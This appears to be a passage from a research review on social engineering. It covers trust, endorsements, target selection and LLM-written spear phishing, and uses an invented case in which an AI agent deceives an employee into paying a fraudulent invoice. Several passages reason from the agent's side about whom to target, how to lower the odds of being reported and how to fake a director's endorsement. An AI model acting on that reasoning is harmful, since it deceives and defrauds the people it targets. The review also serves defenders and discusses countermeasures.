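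People may also comply with a stranger who has authority over them. Jagatic and colleagues cite a test at West Point, the American military academy, in which 400 cadets received an email about their grades from an invented colonel. About 80% followed the link. None of them could have known the colonel, so his rank must have been part of the reason. But cadets have unusually strong reasons to obey a colonel and to care about their grades, and without a matching email from someone of no rank, it is impossible to say how much the rank added.

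### Mutual friends and friend recommendations

Researchers can use contact requests on social network sites to test the effect of weaker associations, because people often see a mutual friend or a recommendation next to the request. Someone who accepts a request also gives up less than someone who falls for a phishing email. The new contact can usually see more of their profile, but they have not yet given up a password or money.

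Impersonating a friend also makes people more likely to accept a contact request. *Reverse Social Engineering Attacks in Online Social Networks*, by Irani, Balduzzi and colleagues, cites a Facebook experiment in which researchers copied the profiles of five people who had agreed to take part. The researchers used the copies to send contact requests to the five people's 705 friends, who were all already connected to the real person. Each copy had more than 60% of its requests accepted. The researchers also sent requests to the same friends from five profiles of invented strangers. Four of these had acceptance rates below 30%, and the fifth reached 40%.

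The researchers then sent a suspicious link to the people who had accepted. About half clicked, and it made no significant difference whether the link came from a copied friend or an invented stranger. The friend's identity may still have mattered after two people were connected, because the two groups could have clicked at similar rates for different reasons. Those who received the link from a stranger had already accepted a stranger's request, so they were probably more trusting than average.

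Four people warned the real owner of a profile that something odd was going on. But most of those who became suspicious had accepted the request before they warned anyone, which would have been enough for an attacker who wanted only to read their profiles.

People also seem more willing to accept a friend request from a stranger when they have a friend in common. Benenson and colleagues mention an experiment in which an automated attack used 102 fake accounts to befriend more than 3,000 Facebook users. The accounts first sent requests to 5,053 people picked at random, and 19.3% accepted. They then sent requests to 3,517 friends of people who had accepted, and 54.6% accepted. The rate rose with the number of mutual friends, up to about 80%.

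Part of this increase may come from who received the second round of requests rather than from mutual friends. In the first round, users with many friends were more likely to accept a request from a stranger. Such users are also more likely to appear on someone else's friend list, so the second round probably reached more of them. To isolate the effect of mutual friends, the researchers would have had to show similar people the same request with and without a mutual friend.

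The mutual friends had only accepted a request from the fake accounts, perhaps without much thought, and the site displayed this as a connection. The next person may have taken it as a recommendation, which it wasn't. Each acceptance also made the next request look more credible. In the invoice case, an agent could similarly exchange a few polite emails with people around Ruth, and then truthfully say that it was in touch with them.

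Irani and colleagues got Facebook itself to suggest fake profiles to people as possible friends, then waited for those people to get in touch. They call this reverse social engineering because the victim makes the first move, which may make the victim less suspicious. Each of the five profiles had 50,000 targets. Over a month, between 0.05% and 0.35% of them sent a friend request, depending on the profile.

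An earlier test account did better over a longer period, drawing requests from more than 17,000 people in nine months, out of over 500,000 to whom Facebook could have suggested it. It averaged 45 requests a day at first and 75 after the researchers began accepting them. The researchers attribute the increase to the account's growing number of friends and to new recommendations based on mutual friends.

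About 10% of the messages to the fake profiles on Facebook mentioned the site's recommendation. On Friendster, another social network, users could only see that a fake profile had visited theirs. Some visited it in return, but very few made contact. Irani and colleagues conclude that people need an excuse to approach a stranger, and that having one matters more than an attractive photograph. That is plausible, but the two sites differed in many other ways, and there was no comparison group of Facebook users who found the profiles without a recommendation. The photographs clearly mattered too, because the profile with a cartoon picture was the least successful on Facebook.

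### Endorsements that are real

In all these experiments, the trusted person had endorsed nothing, but in affinity fraud a trusted person may sincerely recommend a scam. *Affinity Fraud* (2023), a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), uses the term for investment scams aimed at identifiable groups, often religious or ethnic communities. The fraudsters commonly persuade respected leaders that the investment is sound, and the leaders then recommend it to the rest of the group. Many of the leaders lose money too. According to the SEC's *Investor Alert*, the group can also be a particular workforce, and some of these frauds have targeted members of the military.

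This matches the case where the agent misleads Bakker about the invoice and he sincerely asks Ruth to pay it, so phoning him would not protect her.

A trusted person's involvement can also delay the discovery of a fraud. The SEC warns that victims may be more hesitant to report a fraud when someone they look up to, such as a leader of their group, took part in it. Ruth might hesitate to report a payment that a director had supported, especially if she thought he would get into trouble.

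The SEC's warnings describe how such frauds work, but they do not measure how much a leader's support adds. Some numbers are available for Wincapita, a Finnish Ponzi scheme that paid earlier investors with money from later ones. It advertised returns of several hundred percent a year and took in more than 100 million euros between 2003 and 2008. People could join only if an existing member invited them, so the police investigation produced a record of who had brought in whom.

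Rantala (2019) used this record in *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?* to trace how the scheme spread from person to person. A few members had invited a great many people, while most had invited few or none. This pattern helped the scheme grow and survive. It also suggests that somebody who won over one of the busiest inviters could have reached far more people than by winning over a typical member.

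Rantala (2017), in *Keeping Up with the Ponzis*, found that people invested more when the person who invited them was older, had more education or earned more than they did. The effect of income was strongest when the inviter earned only slightly more than the newcomer. Rantala suggests that people were trying to keep up with those around them. If so, a slightly more successful neighbour may be better at persuading someone to invest than a distant millionaire.

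These results cover only people who had already decided to join. The data do not show how many people refused an invitation, and nobody could join without one, so there are no uninvited investors to compare them with. The data therefore cannot show how much more often people say yes to a real endorsement than to a stranger. The case does show that real endorsements can spread a fraud widely, and that who gives them affects how much money people risk.

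### Comparing relationships at work

The experiments on friends and strangers do not show which of Ruth's colleagues would be most persuasive. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* explores that question by simulating phishing at Enron, using about 34,000 emails from 149 employees. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played the employees. The simulated attacker controlled an employee's account and wrote to colleagues from it, as criminals do in lateral phishing.

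For each email, the model playing the recipient received a description of the employee's role, some of the employee's recent messages and any earlier correspondence with the sender. It was also warned that an attacker might control the sender's account. The model could mark the email as phishing, ignore it, click on a link or download an attachment, and only the last two counted as a successful attack.

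The researchers report most of their results as AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that a detector rates a random phishing email as more suspicious than a random legitimate one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a detector gives two phishing emails suspicion scores of 3 and 5, and three legitimate emails scores of 1, 2 and 4. The phishing email has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one phishing and one legitimate email, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

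A lower AUC means that the simulated recipients were worse at telling the attacker's emails from genuine ones. Because they accepted or rejected each email without scoring it, AUC is the average of the share of phishing emails they rejected and the share of legitimate emails they accepted. When the attacker picked targets at random, the recipients rejected about 66.7% of the phishing emails and accepted about 95.8% of the legitimate ones, which gives the AUC of 0.812 in the first row of the table.

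| How the attacker chose | Apparent sender | Recipient | AUC |
|---|---|---|---:|
| At random | Any employee | Any employee | 0.812 |
| Most frequent contact | Any employee | The person they email most | 0.734 |
| Same team | Teammate | Teammate | 0.621 |
| Direct authority | Manager | Direct report | 0.563 |
| Contact between departments | Liaison | Liaison in another unit | 0.524 |
| Indirect authority | Manager's manager | Indirect report | 0.463 |

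Closeness was not the best predictor of success. Liaisons, who handle occasional business between departments, had less regular contact than teammates but were harder to protect. The researchers suggest that close teammates may use other channels more, so an unusual email request stands out. They suggest that people in different departments rely on formal email, and that a message from another department needs less explanation. They did not test this, but it fits the invented figures for Bakker's office, where Pia dealt with him constantly and still questioned about a third of his requests.

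The lowest score, 0.463, is for the relationship between an employee and her manager's manager, such as Ruth and Bakker in an earlier example. This is slightly worse than guessing, which means that the simulated recipients rejected phishing emails a little less often than legitimate ones. Recipients may find a senior manager's email hard to judge because they have few earlier ones to compare it with, and they may be reluctant to question someone so senior.

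In this part of the simulation, choosing a frequent contact helped the attacker only when it could also read earlier correspondence. Without that correspondence, the recipients missed 22% of the phishing emails to random targets and 21% of those to frequent contacts. With it, they missed 33% and about 49%. A few earlier emails were enough, because the AUC fell from 0.874 with none to 0.731 with five, and did not fall further with ten or twenty.

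Automatic detectors also performed worse when the attacker could use this history. The AUC of Glimpse, which detects AI-written text, fell from 0.736 to 0.513 for emails to frequent contacts. One phishing classifier's AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.599 and another's from 0.854 to 0.661. The second classifier still ranked phishing emails somewhat better than chance, but at its normal cut-off it missed 95% of them. It raised no false alarms, so a lower cut-off might have caught more. When a second hijacked account sent supporting messages first, the simulated recipients' AUC fell from 0.734 to 0.604 and they missed 75% of the phishing emails.

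### How far to trust the ranking

The recipients were language models rather than people, so they could not phone the sender, as Owen does, or ask a colleague. They may also have learned from their training text that employees defer to senior managers, so their responses may overstate or understate how much real employees defer.

Simulated recipients could respond very differently from people. They caught all of the roughly 20 emails that tried to steal login details, even when the attacker wrote to frequent contacts and had read their correspondence. In the Indiana experiment, 72% of students gave their passwords to an apparent friend. The two tests are two decades apart, and only the simulated recipients were warned that the sender might be an impostor. Still, simulated recipients that never fall for this kind of request are a poor guide to how often people would. The type of request also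 mattered a great deal, since the same recipients missed 92% of the emails that sought information for later attacks.

The sender's and recipient's ranks also changed together. An email from a manager's manager went from a senior person to a more junior one, while teammates had similar ranks. A low AUC for emails from a manager's manager could mean that senior people are convincing senders, that junior people are easier to deceive, or both. An agent choosing whom to approach would need to know which. If the cause is that junior people are easier to deceive, the agent should look for junior recipients, and using Bakker's name might add little.

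The way the simulation picked people adds to the problem. For random targets and frequent contacts, the researchers drew ten pairs of employees from the 500 pairs with the most correspondence, so even a "random" recipient was someone the sender already wrote to fairly often, and none were strangers. For the named relationships, the attacking model chose the recipients and knew which relationship it was exploiting, so it may have picked more suitable people or written more suitable messages. A cleaner test would send the same request to the same recipients and change only the name on it.

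AUC also measures how well recipients tell two kinds of email apart, not how often they comply. A recipient who opened every email and one who rejected every email would both score 0.5, although only the first would fall for the attacks.

Comparing compliance requires the share of phishing emails that recipients missed. This can be estimated from the AUC by assuming that recipients wrongly rejected 4.2% of legitimate emails, as they did in the main tests. The estimates are 72% for teammates, 83% for managers writing to direct reports and 91% for liaisons. For a manager's manager, the same calculation gives an impossible 103%, so recipients must have rejected more legitimate emails in that test, at least 7.4%. The AUC values for the four named relationships may therefore not be strictly comparable with those for random targets and frequent contacts. Some differences among the four are also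 small. The gap between managers (0.563) and liaisons (0.524) could be due to chance, since there were 100 phishing emails of each type, sent from only ten accounts.

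## When selecting a few people beats contacting many

An agent that needs two employees to do something can write to everyone it can reach, or to a few people it expects to comply. Choosing a few takes research that may be wrong, but each extra recipient might report the message. The better option depends on how often recipients comply, how much work each one takes and how likely they are to report the message.

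### One example in numbers

Suppose an agent sends employees of a large company a request that mentions Bakker. A person picked at random complies 2% of the time, and a person who strongly trusts Bakker complies 20% of the time. Either has a 1% chance of reporting the message. These figures are invented.

If 2% of random people and 20% of well-chosen ones can be persuaded, the agent can expect two successes from contacting either 100 random people or 10 well-chosen ones. If each person reports with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report from *n* people is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is 1%, this chance is 63% for 100 people and 10% for 10.

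An agent will rarely choose that well. If only 30% of the people on its list trust Bakker, as in the earlier example of flagged contacts, and the others comply 2% of the time, the average success rate is 7.4%. The agent would then have to contact 27 people to expect two successes.

| How the agent chooses | Success rate | People needed | Chance of a report if 1% report | Chance of a report if 5% report |
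|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | 2% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Every choice right | 20% | 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 30% of choices right | 7.4% | 27 | 24% | 75% |

Two expected successes are not a guarantee. In each row, the agent has an 11–13% chance of getting none at all.

An agent that needs only one success can write to people one at a time and stop when someone complies. If each person complies with probability *s*, reports the message with probability *r* and otherwise ignores it, the chance of a success before any report is *s*/(*s* + *r*). When *r* is 1%, this chance is 67% for random recipients, 88% for the list that is 30% right and 95% for perfect choices. When *r* is 5%, the chances fall to 29%, 60% and 80%.

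The assumption that everyone is equally likely to report is doubtful. Ruth rarely questions Bakker, so she would probably also be slow to report a message that mentions him. Choosing people like her may therefore be safer for the agent than the table indicates. But if the agent wrongly believes that someone trusts Bakker, that person might report the message because they wonder why it mentions him.

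Defenders can make an attempt more likely to be reported by raising the reporting rate. In the table, if 5% of recipients report instead of 1%, the chance that someone reports an attempt based on the imperfect list rises from 24% to 75%. Defenders can also reduce how often people comply. If people who trust Bakker checked unusual requests and so complied only 10% of the time, even an agent that chose perfectly would need to contact 20 people instead of 10. Its chance of being reported would then rise from 10% to 18% with 1% reporting, and from 40% to 64% with 5%.

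A security team needs to investigate after a single report, because waiting for a second would miss most attempts that target a few well-chosen people. If ten recipients each have a 5% chance of reporting, the chance of two or more reports is 9%.

### What criminals did before capable language models

In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) looked for lateral phishing in 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations between April and October 2018. They found 154 hijacked accounts at 33 of the organisations that had sent phishing emails to 101,276 people.

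Most of the attackers made little use of the account owner's relationships. They used 63 accounts to write to a wide range of people who mostly had no close connection to the owner. They used 39 to write to the organisation at large and 2 to write to other organisations in the same industry. The pattern was unclear for 6 accounts.

The attackers behind the remaining 44 accounts did write to many of the owner's recent contacts. Ho and colleagues put an account in this group if the phishing reached at least a third of the people the owner had emailed in the previous 30 days. This is a very loose form of selection, because it relies on the owner knowing these people but does not pick out the few who would act on the owner's word. Across all 154 accounts, more than 94% of the attackers wrote to over 100 people.

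The messages were mostly generic too. Ho and colleagues found 180 incidents, counting emails with the same subject line from the same account as one incident. Only 13 incidents (7%) relied on specific details about the recipient or organisation, and only 3 addressed recipients by name. Most of the others mentioned a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account.

Few recipients fell for these messages. Ho and colleagues estimate that 17 of the 154 accounts (11%) led to at least one further hijacked account, for a total of 23. They report one new account per 542 colleagues contacted, though this figure appears to cover only the attackers who succeeded. The best attacker needed to contact only 26. All the attackers together wrote to 41,740 colleagues, or about 1,815 for each new account. The real success rate was probably higher, because the estimate counts a colleague's account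 only if it also went on to send phishing emails.

Even one success per 542 people is less than a tenth of the 2% success rate in the invented example. At the lower rate, an attacker who does not select targets has to write to hundreds of people to expect one success.

The risk of a report also seems to have been lower than in the example. Employees or administrators reported 101 of the 180 incidents (56%), and the average incident reached roughly 560 people. That share is about what we would expect if each recipient had a 0.15% chance of reporting. If only colleagues could report, the chance would be about 0.35% per colleague. At these rates, an email to ten people would have had only a 1–4% chance of being reported. This calculation is very rough, because incidents varied in size and the data leave out any that nobody noticed.

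The study also doesn't show that careful selection was rare, although it does show that mass mailings from hijacked accounts were common. Ho and colleagues learned of attacks from reports and from a detector that looked partly for emails with many recipients. An attacker who wrote to three carefully chosen people would probably have gone undetected.

### Whether effort explains the mass mailings

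Ho and colleagues suggest two reasons why so many attackers kept their methods simple. Generic emails may have worked well enough that extra research was not worth the time. Or, as spam filters and users got better at spotting phishing from outside senders, criminals who used to send it may have switched to hijacked accounts without changing their methods. The researchers could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

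Attackers did extra work in 48 of the 154 accounts (31%). In 27 accounts, they wrote back to recipients who had questioned the email and assured them that it was genuine. In 30, they quickly deleted traces of the phishing so that the account's owner would not notice. Much of this effort went into people who had already replied. These people were far fewer than those who had received the email, and probably more promising.

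Contacting many people without researching each one makes economic sense if the research costs more than it brings in. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing bank passwords from the names of people's dogs. A dog's name may occasionally open an account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

### Letting gullible people select themselves

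Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out how costly mistaken choices can be. In his model, a share *d* of the population is "viable", meaning that an attack on them brings in a net gain *G*. An attack on anyone else loses its cost, *C*. Attacking everyone pays only if

*d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*).

If 1% of people are viable, a success must therefore bring in more than 99 times the cost of an attack.

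An attacker who cannot profit from attacking everyone has to choose targets, and this becomes much harder as viable people become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times the cost of an attack, and the attacker can rank a random viable person above a random unviable one 90% of the time (an AUC of 0.9). If 10% of people are viable, the most profitable strategy is to attack about 25% of the population, which reaches 82% of the viable people. If only 1% are viable, the most profitable strategy is to attack 1.6% of the population, which reaches 34% of the viable people. A tenfold drop in the number of viable people therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24.

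Better predictions would help, but to make them an attacker must learn what victims have in common. That takes many examples of victims, who are hard to find without good predictions, a problem Herley calls a Catch-22.

To raise its success rate from 2% to 20% in the invented example, the agent needs a sign about 12 times as common among people who would comply as among those who would not. For comparison, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, also by Herley, notes that a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women who have breast cancer as among those who do not. Medical researchers reached that level of accuracy with decades of work and millions of examples.

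Herley's problem is less severe within a company. He considered scams in which perhaps one person in 10,000 or 100,000 is a viable target, while in the earlier example 5% of Bakker's contacts trusted him strongly. An agent with access to old emails can also learn who tends to question Bakker from the replies to his ordinary requests, without having to deceive anyone first.

Scammers who write to millions of strangers have no such records and cannot look up who is gullible. Herley argues that they find gullible people by making the first email implausible. Of the scam emails in one online collection, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although most people associate such stories with fraud. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes work. An implausible story deters people who would reply at first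 but later become suspicious. A more plausible story would attract more victims, but also more people who never pay, and Herley expects that the conversations with them would cost more than the extra victims brought in.

Herley did not test this explanation by comparing the profits from plausible and implausible emails. Scammers may also copy old stories simply because those stories have worked before.

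Self-selection beats looking for people who trust Bakker when the sender can reach a huge number of people, the first message costs little to send and no available record shows who would comply. It also requires that being reported does the sender little damage. Herley assumes in his model that internet attackers run a negligible risk of being caught, so only costs limit them. That may be true of a scammer with a disposable address, but a criminal using a hijacked account can lose it after one report, and a supplier whose agent sent absurd emails could lose the customer. In the invoice case, only Ruth and Owen can approve the payment, and a story silly enough to screen out careful people would probably put off both of them.

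Wrong choices waste attackers' time, so Herley proposed that defenders add plausible false targets. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) tested this in a simulation and found that scammers lost money once decoys made up a large enough share of the people they contacted. At most decoy shares, scammers still got money from about half of the real victims they reached, but they reached fewer of them. Decoys would probably be less effective against an agent that chooses people from their correspondence, because an invented employee would need a convincing history of dealing with Bakker.

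### What cheaper effort would change

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that criminals have had to choose between sending the same attack to millions of people and studying one valuable target closely, because close study took too much human work to repeat for everyone. Language models could remove the need to choose. One of the paper's examples is malicious software that sends itself only to contacts over whom the victim has authority, rather than to all of the victim's contacts.

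Language models can already read large numbers of emails cheaply. Carlini and colleagues had them search about half a million emails from 150 Enron employees for secrets such as passwords. With the most economical models, this cost roughly 60 to 100 dollars, or less than a dollar per employee. Working out who trusts whom is harder than finding a password, but the cost of reading the emails would no longer be a reason not to try. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) likewise concludes that automated phishing is almost always more profitable than traditional phishing once an attacker has recovered the cost of developing it.

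However, lower costs do not always favour careful selection, because they reduce the cost of both research and mistakes. In Herley's model, if a success brings in 99 euros and an attack costs 1 euro, attacking everyone is profitable when more than 1% of people are viable targets. If the cost falls to 10 cents, the threshold drops to just over 0.1%.

Much of the work in a scam comes after the first reply, in the conversation with the victim. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argue in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that this work is what limits scams, and that language models will let one scammer run thousands of conversations at once. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams, in which workers spend weeks building emotional intimacy before they ask the victim to invest. The researchers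 found that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that language models could readily take over. If so, scammers could talk to everyone who replied, and would have less reason to discourage doubtful people with a ridiculous story.

Better models make it cheaper to research and talk to people, but they don't make a hijacked account any easier to keep after somebody reports it. As models improve, the risk of being reported should therefore matter more when attackers decide how many people to contact, which would push those with something to lose towards choosing fewer.

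Reported phishing shows little sign of this shift. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examined 6,000 phishing emails from a collection that began in September 2023. Those classed as spear phishing scored only 8.6% for personalisation, compared with 75–92% for emails that language models wrote using public social media data. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of text-message scams that people had posted about on Reddit, found that more than 95% were similar in content. Scams that wait for the recipient to reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, about when chatbots became widely available. The timing is consistent with criminals using chatbots to converse with more people, but does not prove it. Like the data on hijacked accounts, both collections depend on somebody noticing the scam, so they would contain few carefully targeted attempts.

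### Choosing people who will spread a message

An agent that wants to spread a claim or build support for a decision, rather than get a single approval, needs people who will pass the message on. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) studies how to choose them, a problem known as influence maximisation. Given a network and a number *k*, the task is to find the *k* people to persuade first so that the expected number eventually persuaded is as large as possible.

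In one of Kempe and colleagues' models, each newly persuaded person gets a single chance to persuade each of their contacts, and the process ends when nobody new is persuaded. No efficient method is known for finding the best *k* people to start with. A simple method starts with the person who would produce the largest expected spread, then repeatedly adds whoever would increase it most. Kempe and colleagues proved that this method achieves at least about 63% of the best possible expected spread.

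The method takes into account that well-connected people often know the same people. Suppose Bakker deals with six colleagues, Milan with five of the same six, and Sanne with three others. Each of them has a 50% chance of persuading each colleague they deal with, and the colleagues do not pass the message on. If the agent has already persuaded Bakker, adding Milan raises the expected number of people persuaded by 2.25, which counts Milan himself and an extra 25 percentage points for each of the five shared colleagues. Adding Sanne raises it by 2.5, although she has fewer contacts.

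Kempe and colleagues tested the method by simulating how influence spreads among 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. In one model, the method reached about 18% more people than starting with the best-connected physicists. In another, when there were more than 12 starting physicists, choosing them at random worked better than choosing the best-connected ones, because the first well-connected physicist had already reached much the same people as the rest would. The researchers chose how strongly the physicists influenced each other, but an agent would have to infer this and would make errors.

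A map of the network may not help much in choosing starters. *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2025) showed that, for the same model of spread on a broad range of random networks, either a few extra random starters can spread further than the best possible choice, or even the best choice does not spread far. According to Stanford GSB's article on this research, *Are Influencers Overrated?*, seven random starters may reach roughly as many people as five ideal ones.

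An agent can also find better-connected people without a relationship graph by picking people at random and asking each to name a friend. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026), a review, describes a field experiment that compared friends of randomly chosen women with women chosen at random. Starting with the friends was more efficient for only 34 of 117 outcomes.

Selection matters much more when an agent needs particular people to act. In the invented example, an agent choosing people at random needed 90 extra recipients, rather than 2, to match 10 well-chosen ones. A message that starts with an obscure employee can still reach a well-connected one through others, but an employee who refuses a request usually ends that attempt.

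Influence maximisation therefore works better than looking for people who trust Bakker when the aim is to reach many people and secrecy does not matter. If a message reaches 1,000 people who each have a 1% chance of reporting it, someone will almost certainly report it. The spread can also die out. The 154 hijacked accounts that Ho and colleagues studied led to 23 more, or about 0.15 each, and the spread needs an average of at least one to sustain itself. Their estimate misses some successes, but the true figure would have to be nearly seven times as high to reach that threshold.

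### Influential people and susceptible people

Someone who is good at persuading others may be hard to persuade. Aral and Walker (2012), in *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks*, measured both traits in an experiment with a Facebook app for sharing opinions about films. When one of 7,730 users did something in the app, such as rating a film, the app automatically notified randomly chosen friends of that user. Over 44 days it sent 41,686 notifications, and 976 friends adopted the app.

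Friends often like the same things, so two friends may adopt the same app without either influencing the other. Aral and Walker could separate influence from shared tastes because the app they studied picked recipients at random and sent everyone the same kind of message. They found that users over 31 were 51% more influential than those under 18, and that susceptibility generally fell with age. Men were 49% more influential than women, and women were 12% less susceptible than men.

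Aral and Walker then used these results to estimate influence and susceptibility scores for 12 million Facebook users. Highly influential people tended not to be susceptible, and almost nobody scored high on both. The scores were based only on age, gender and relationship status, so they describe broad groups and could be badly wrong about an individual.

If the same pattern holds at work, Bakker may be influential but hard to persuade, so an agent may struggle to win his real endorsement. It could avoid that obstacle by falsely claiming his support. This is one reason why security training for senior staff alone would not be enough, since Ruth can approve the payment but might never appear on a list of the company's influential people.

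Influence also depended on who was influencing whom. Women had 46% more influence over men than over other women, and people had the most influence over friends of their own age. A single influence score for each person misses these differences. These results support the idea behind a relationship graph, that who asks matters as well as who is asked, although Aral and Walker did not measure trust.

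Looking for generally susceptible people makes the most sense when an agent knows basic facts about many people but has no record of how they deal with one another and no trusted name to mention. If it has years of Ruth's replies to Bakker, they show more directly than her age or gender how she would respond to his name. Aral and Walker caution that susceptibility may depend on what is being offered. For example, someone who readily tries a film app that a friend uses may still check every invoice.

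## What language models add to targeted deception

To send Ruth a convincing request, an attacker has to find out about her, work out what would look normal to her and write the message. Language models can now do all of this without human help, and in field experiments people clicked on the resulting messages more often than on generic phishing. But these experiments mostly tested the message. None of them let a model decide whom to approach, or measured how much a colleague's name adds to a message's effect.

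### Automation that matched human experts

The usual baseline is an experiment from late 2024 in which Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed a link to 101 people. Generic scam emails got 12% of recipients to click, and emails by human experts got 54%. A tool built on language models also got 54% when it worked alone, and 56% when a person could correct its work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* describes the experiment at length. The researchers later published the same click rates in a journal article, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026).

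The tool searched the web for each participant, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. In 88% of cases the profile was accurate and useful. In 8% the tool found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it described somebody else. A profile of one member of the research team listed people the researcher had worked with. The tool could therefore collect some of the ties that a relationship graph needs, although Heiding and colleagues did not use them to choose recipients.

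Human help made little difference. The people checking the tool's work corrected 8% of the profiles and edited 48% of the emails, usually by changing a few words.

Each group had only about 25 members, so one extra click would have raised that group's click rate by about 4 percentage points. The true difference between the experts and the automated tool could be up to 28 points in either direction. The advantage over generic emails is much more certain, at between 20 and 65 points.

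The tool also had more information to work with than the experts. They wrote a single message about research opportunities for students and sent it to their whole group, while the tool could draw on each person's projects and interests. Both got the same click rate, so the extra details may have added little, or the experts may have made up for lacking them by writing better. Among people who explained their reaction, around 40% in the automated groups said the personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the experts' group.

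The experiment did not compare messages that differed only in whether they named a colleague, so it cannot show what Bakker's name would add. It also did not test target selection. The participants had answered flyers and mailing-list announcements at universities and agreed to receive what they thought would be marketing emails. They had stated their affiliation and field, which helped the tool find the right person. An agent choosing between Ruth and Owen would not have that help and would have to predict which of them was more likely to comply.

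### A larger trial with lower click rates

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. They started with only email addresses. When a web search found information about an address's owner, small language models running on the researchers' own computers used it to write a personalised email. The apparent senders were invented people from outside the university, such as conference organisers, so the recipients had no existing trust in them.

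Of the 3,177 people who received a personalised email from the models, 330 (10.4%) clicked. Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by one of the research institutes involved, says it multiplied the rate by 2.4.

Both figures are probably too high because the groups were not alike. The search found no public information for about half of the employees, so they could only receive generic emails, and they clicked less than other people did. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer. The table gives clicks as a share of delivered emails and combines the trial's two kinds of generic email.

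| Public information about the recipient | Generic email | Personal email by models |
|---|---:|---:|
| None found | 3.6% | – |
| Little | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| A medium amount | 6.6% | 12.1% |
| A lot | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Everyone with public information | 5.9% | 10.4% |

Among people with public information, personal emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones. This clear gain may not come entirely from personal details. One generic email asked people to deal with a password and the other invited them to a survey, while the personal emails were mostly about academic events and collaborations. Some people may have clicked because the topic suited them rather than because of the personal details.

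The people with the most public information were the least likely to click on a personal email, and personalisation made almost no difference for them. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles more and followed them less closely. Their measurements support this only modestly, since about 17% of the words in a long profile typically reappeared in the email, compared with 18% for shorter profiles. Another possibility is that people with many public pages are often senior academics, who receive so many unsolicited invitations that they ignore them.

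Choosing recipients mattered about as much as personalising the message. Personalised emails got a click from 12.4% of people with little or a moderate amount of public information, about twice the rate for people with a lot. An attacker who targeted the people with the most public information would therefore have got fewer clicks per email.

A researcher who wrote personal emails by hand did much better than the models. With the same kind of information, the same invented senders and seven minutes per person, the researcher got 24 of 99 recipients to click. The choice of models may explain why automation fell short here but tied with human experts in the 2024 experiment, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of its time. Czybik and colleagues chose small models because the university required privacy and an attacker might want to avoid a company's servers. When they tried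 ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles. Models have also improved much since, so 10.4% is probably a low estimate of what a current model could achieve with the same people.

The setting probably lowered the rates too. The university had told its staff about the training a week before the first phishing email, and many had been through earlier rounds. In the 2024 experiment, participants expected messages from a study they had joined. Personal emails worked better than generic ones in both trials, but neither trial's click rates would apply to an ordinary office.

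Models can also match people at writing phishing emails for use inside an organisation. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), by Bethany and colleagues, compared model-written and human-written emails in a test on about 9,000 university employees. According to Czybik and colleagues, the models' emails could be as effective as the human ones. The emails were not tailored to individuals, so the test compared writing quality.

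### Which details people believe

The most direct evidence on workplace relationships comes from *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 180 working adults in the US. Participants gave details about their jobs, including the first name of a coworker and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight simulated phishing emails for each person, using four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was, from 0 to 100, and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

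| Level | What the model knew | Mean rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The largest increase came when the model received information about the coworker and the project. It always received the two together, so either one could account for most of the increase.

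Francia and colleagues later sorted the emails by apparent sender. In 300 of the 358 emails at the highest level, a named stranger mentioned the coworker, and participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of these. The published figures imply a rate of only about 21% for the other 58, although the model had the same information for all 358. This suggests that a stranger who mentions a real coworker is more convincing, but the model chose which emails to write this way, so the others may have been weaker for different reasons, for example because some appeared to come from a department.

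None of the emails was written in the coworker's name. They resemble the situation where the agent writes to Ruth as a stranger and mentions Bakker, a case the impersonation experiments did not cover. But participants had supplied the names, so the model never had to guess who worked with whom.

Wrong details made people suspicious. When participants explained their reactions, about two-thirds of their remarks on personal details called the details convincing, and a third called them a reason for doubt. One person noticed a request for lesson plans in a job that involved none, and another noticed a reference to a team that did not exist. Guessing someone's colleague wrongly could also raise suspicion.

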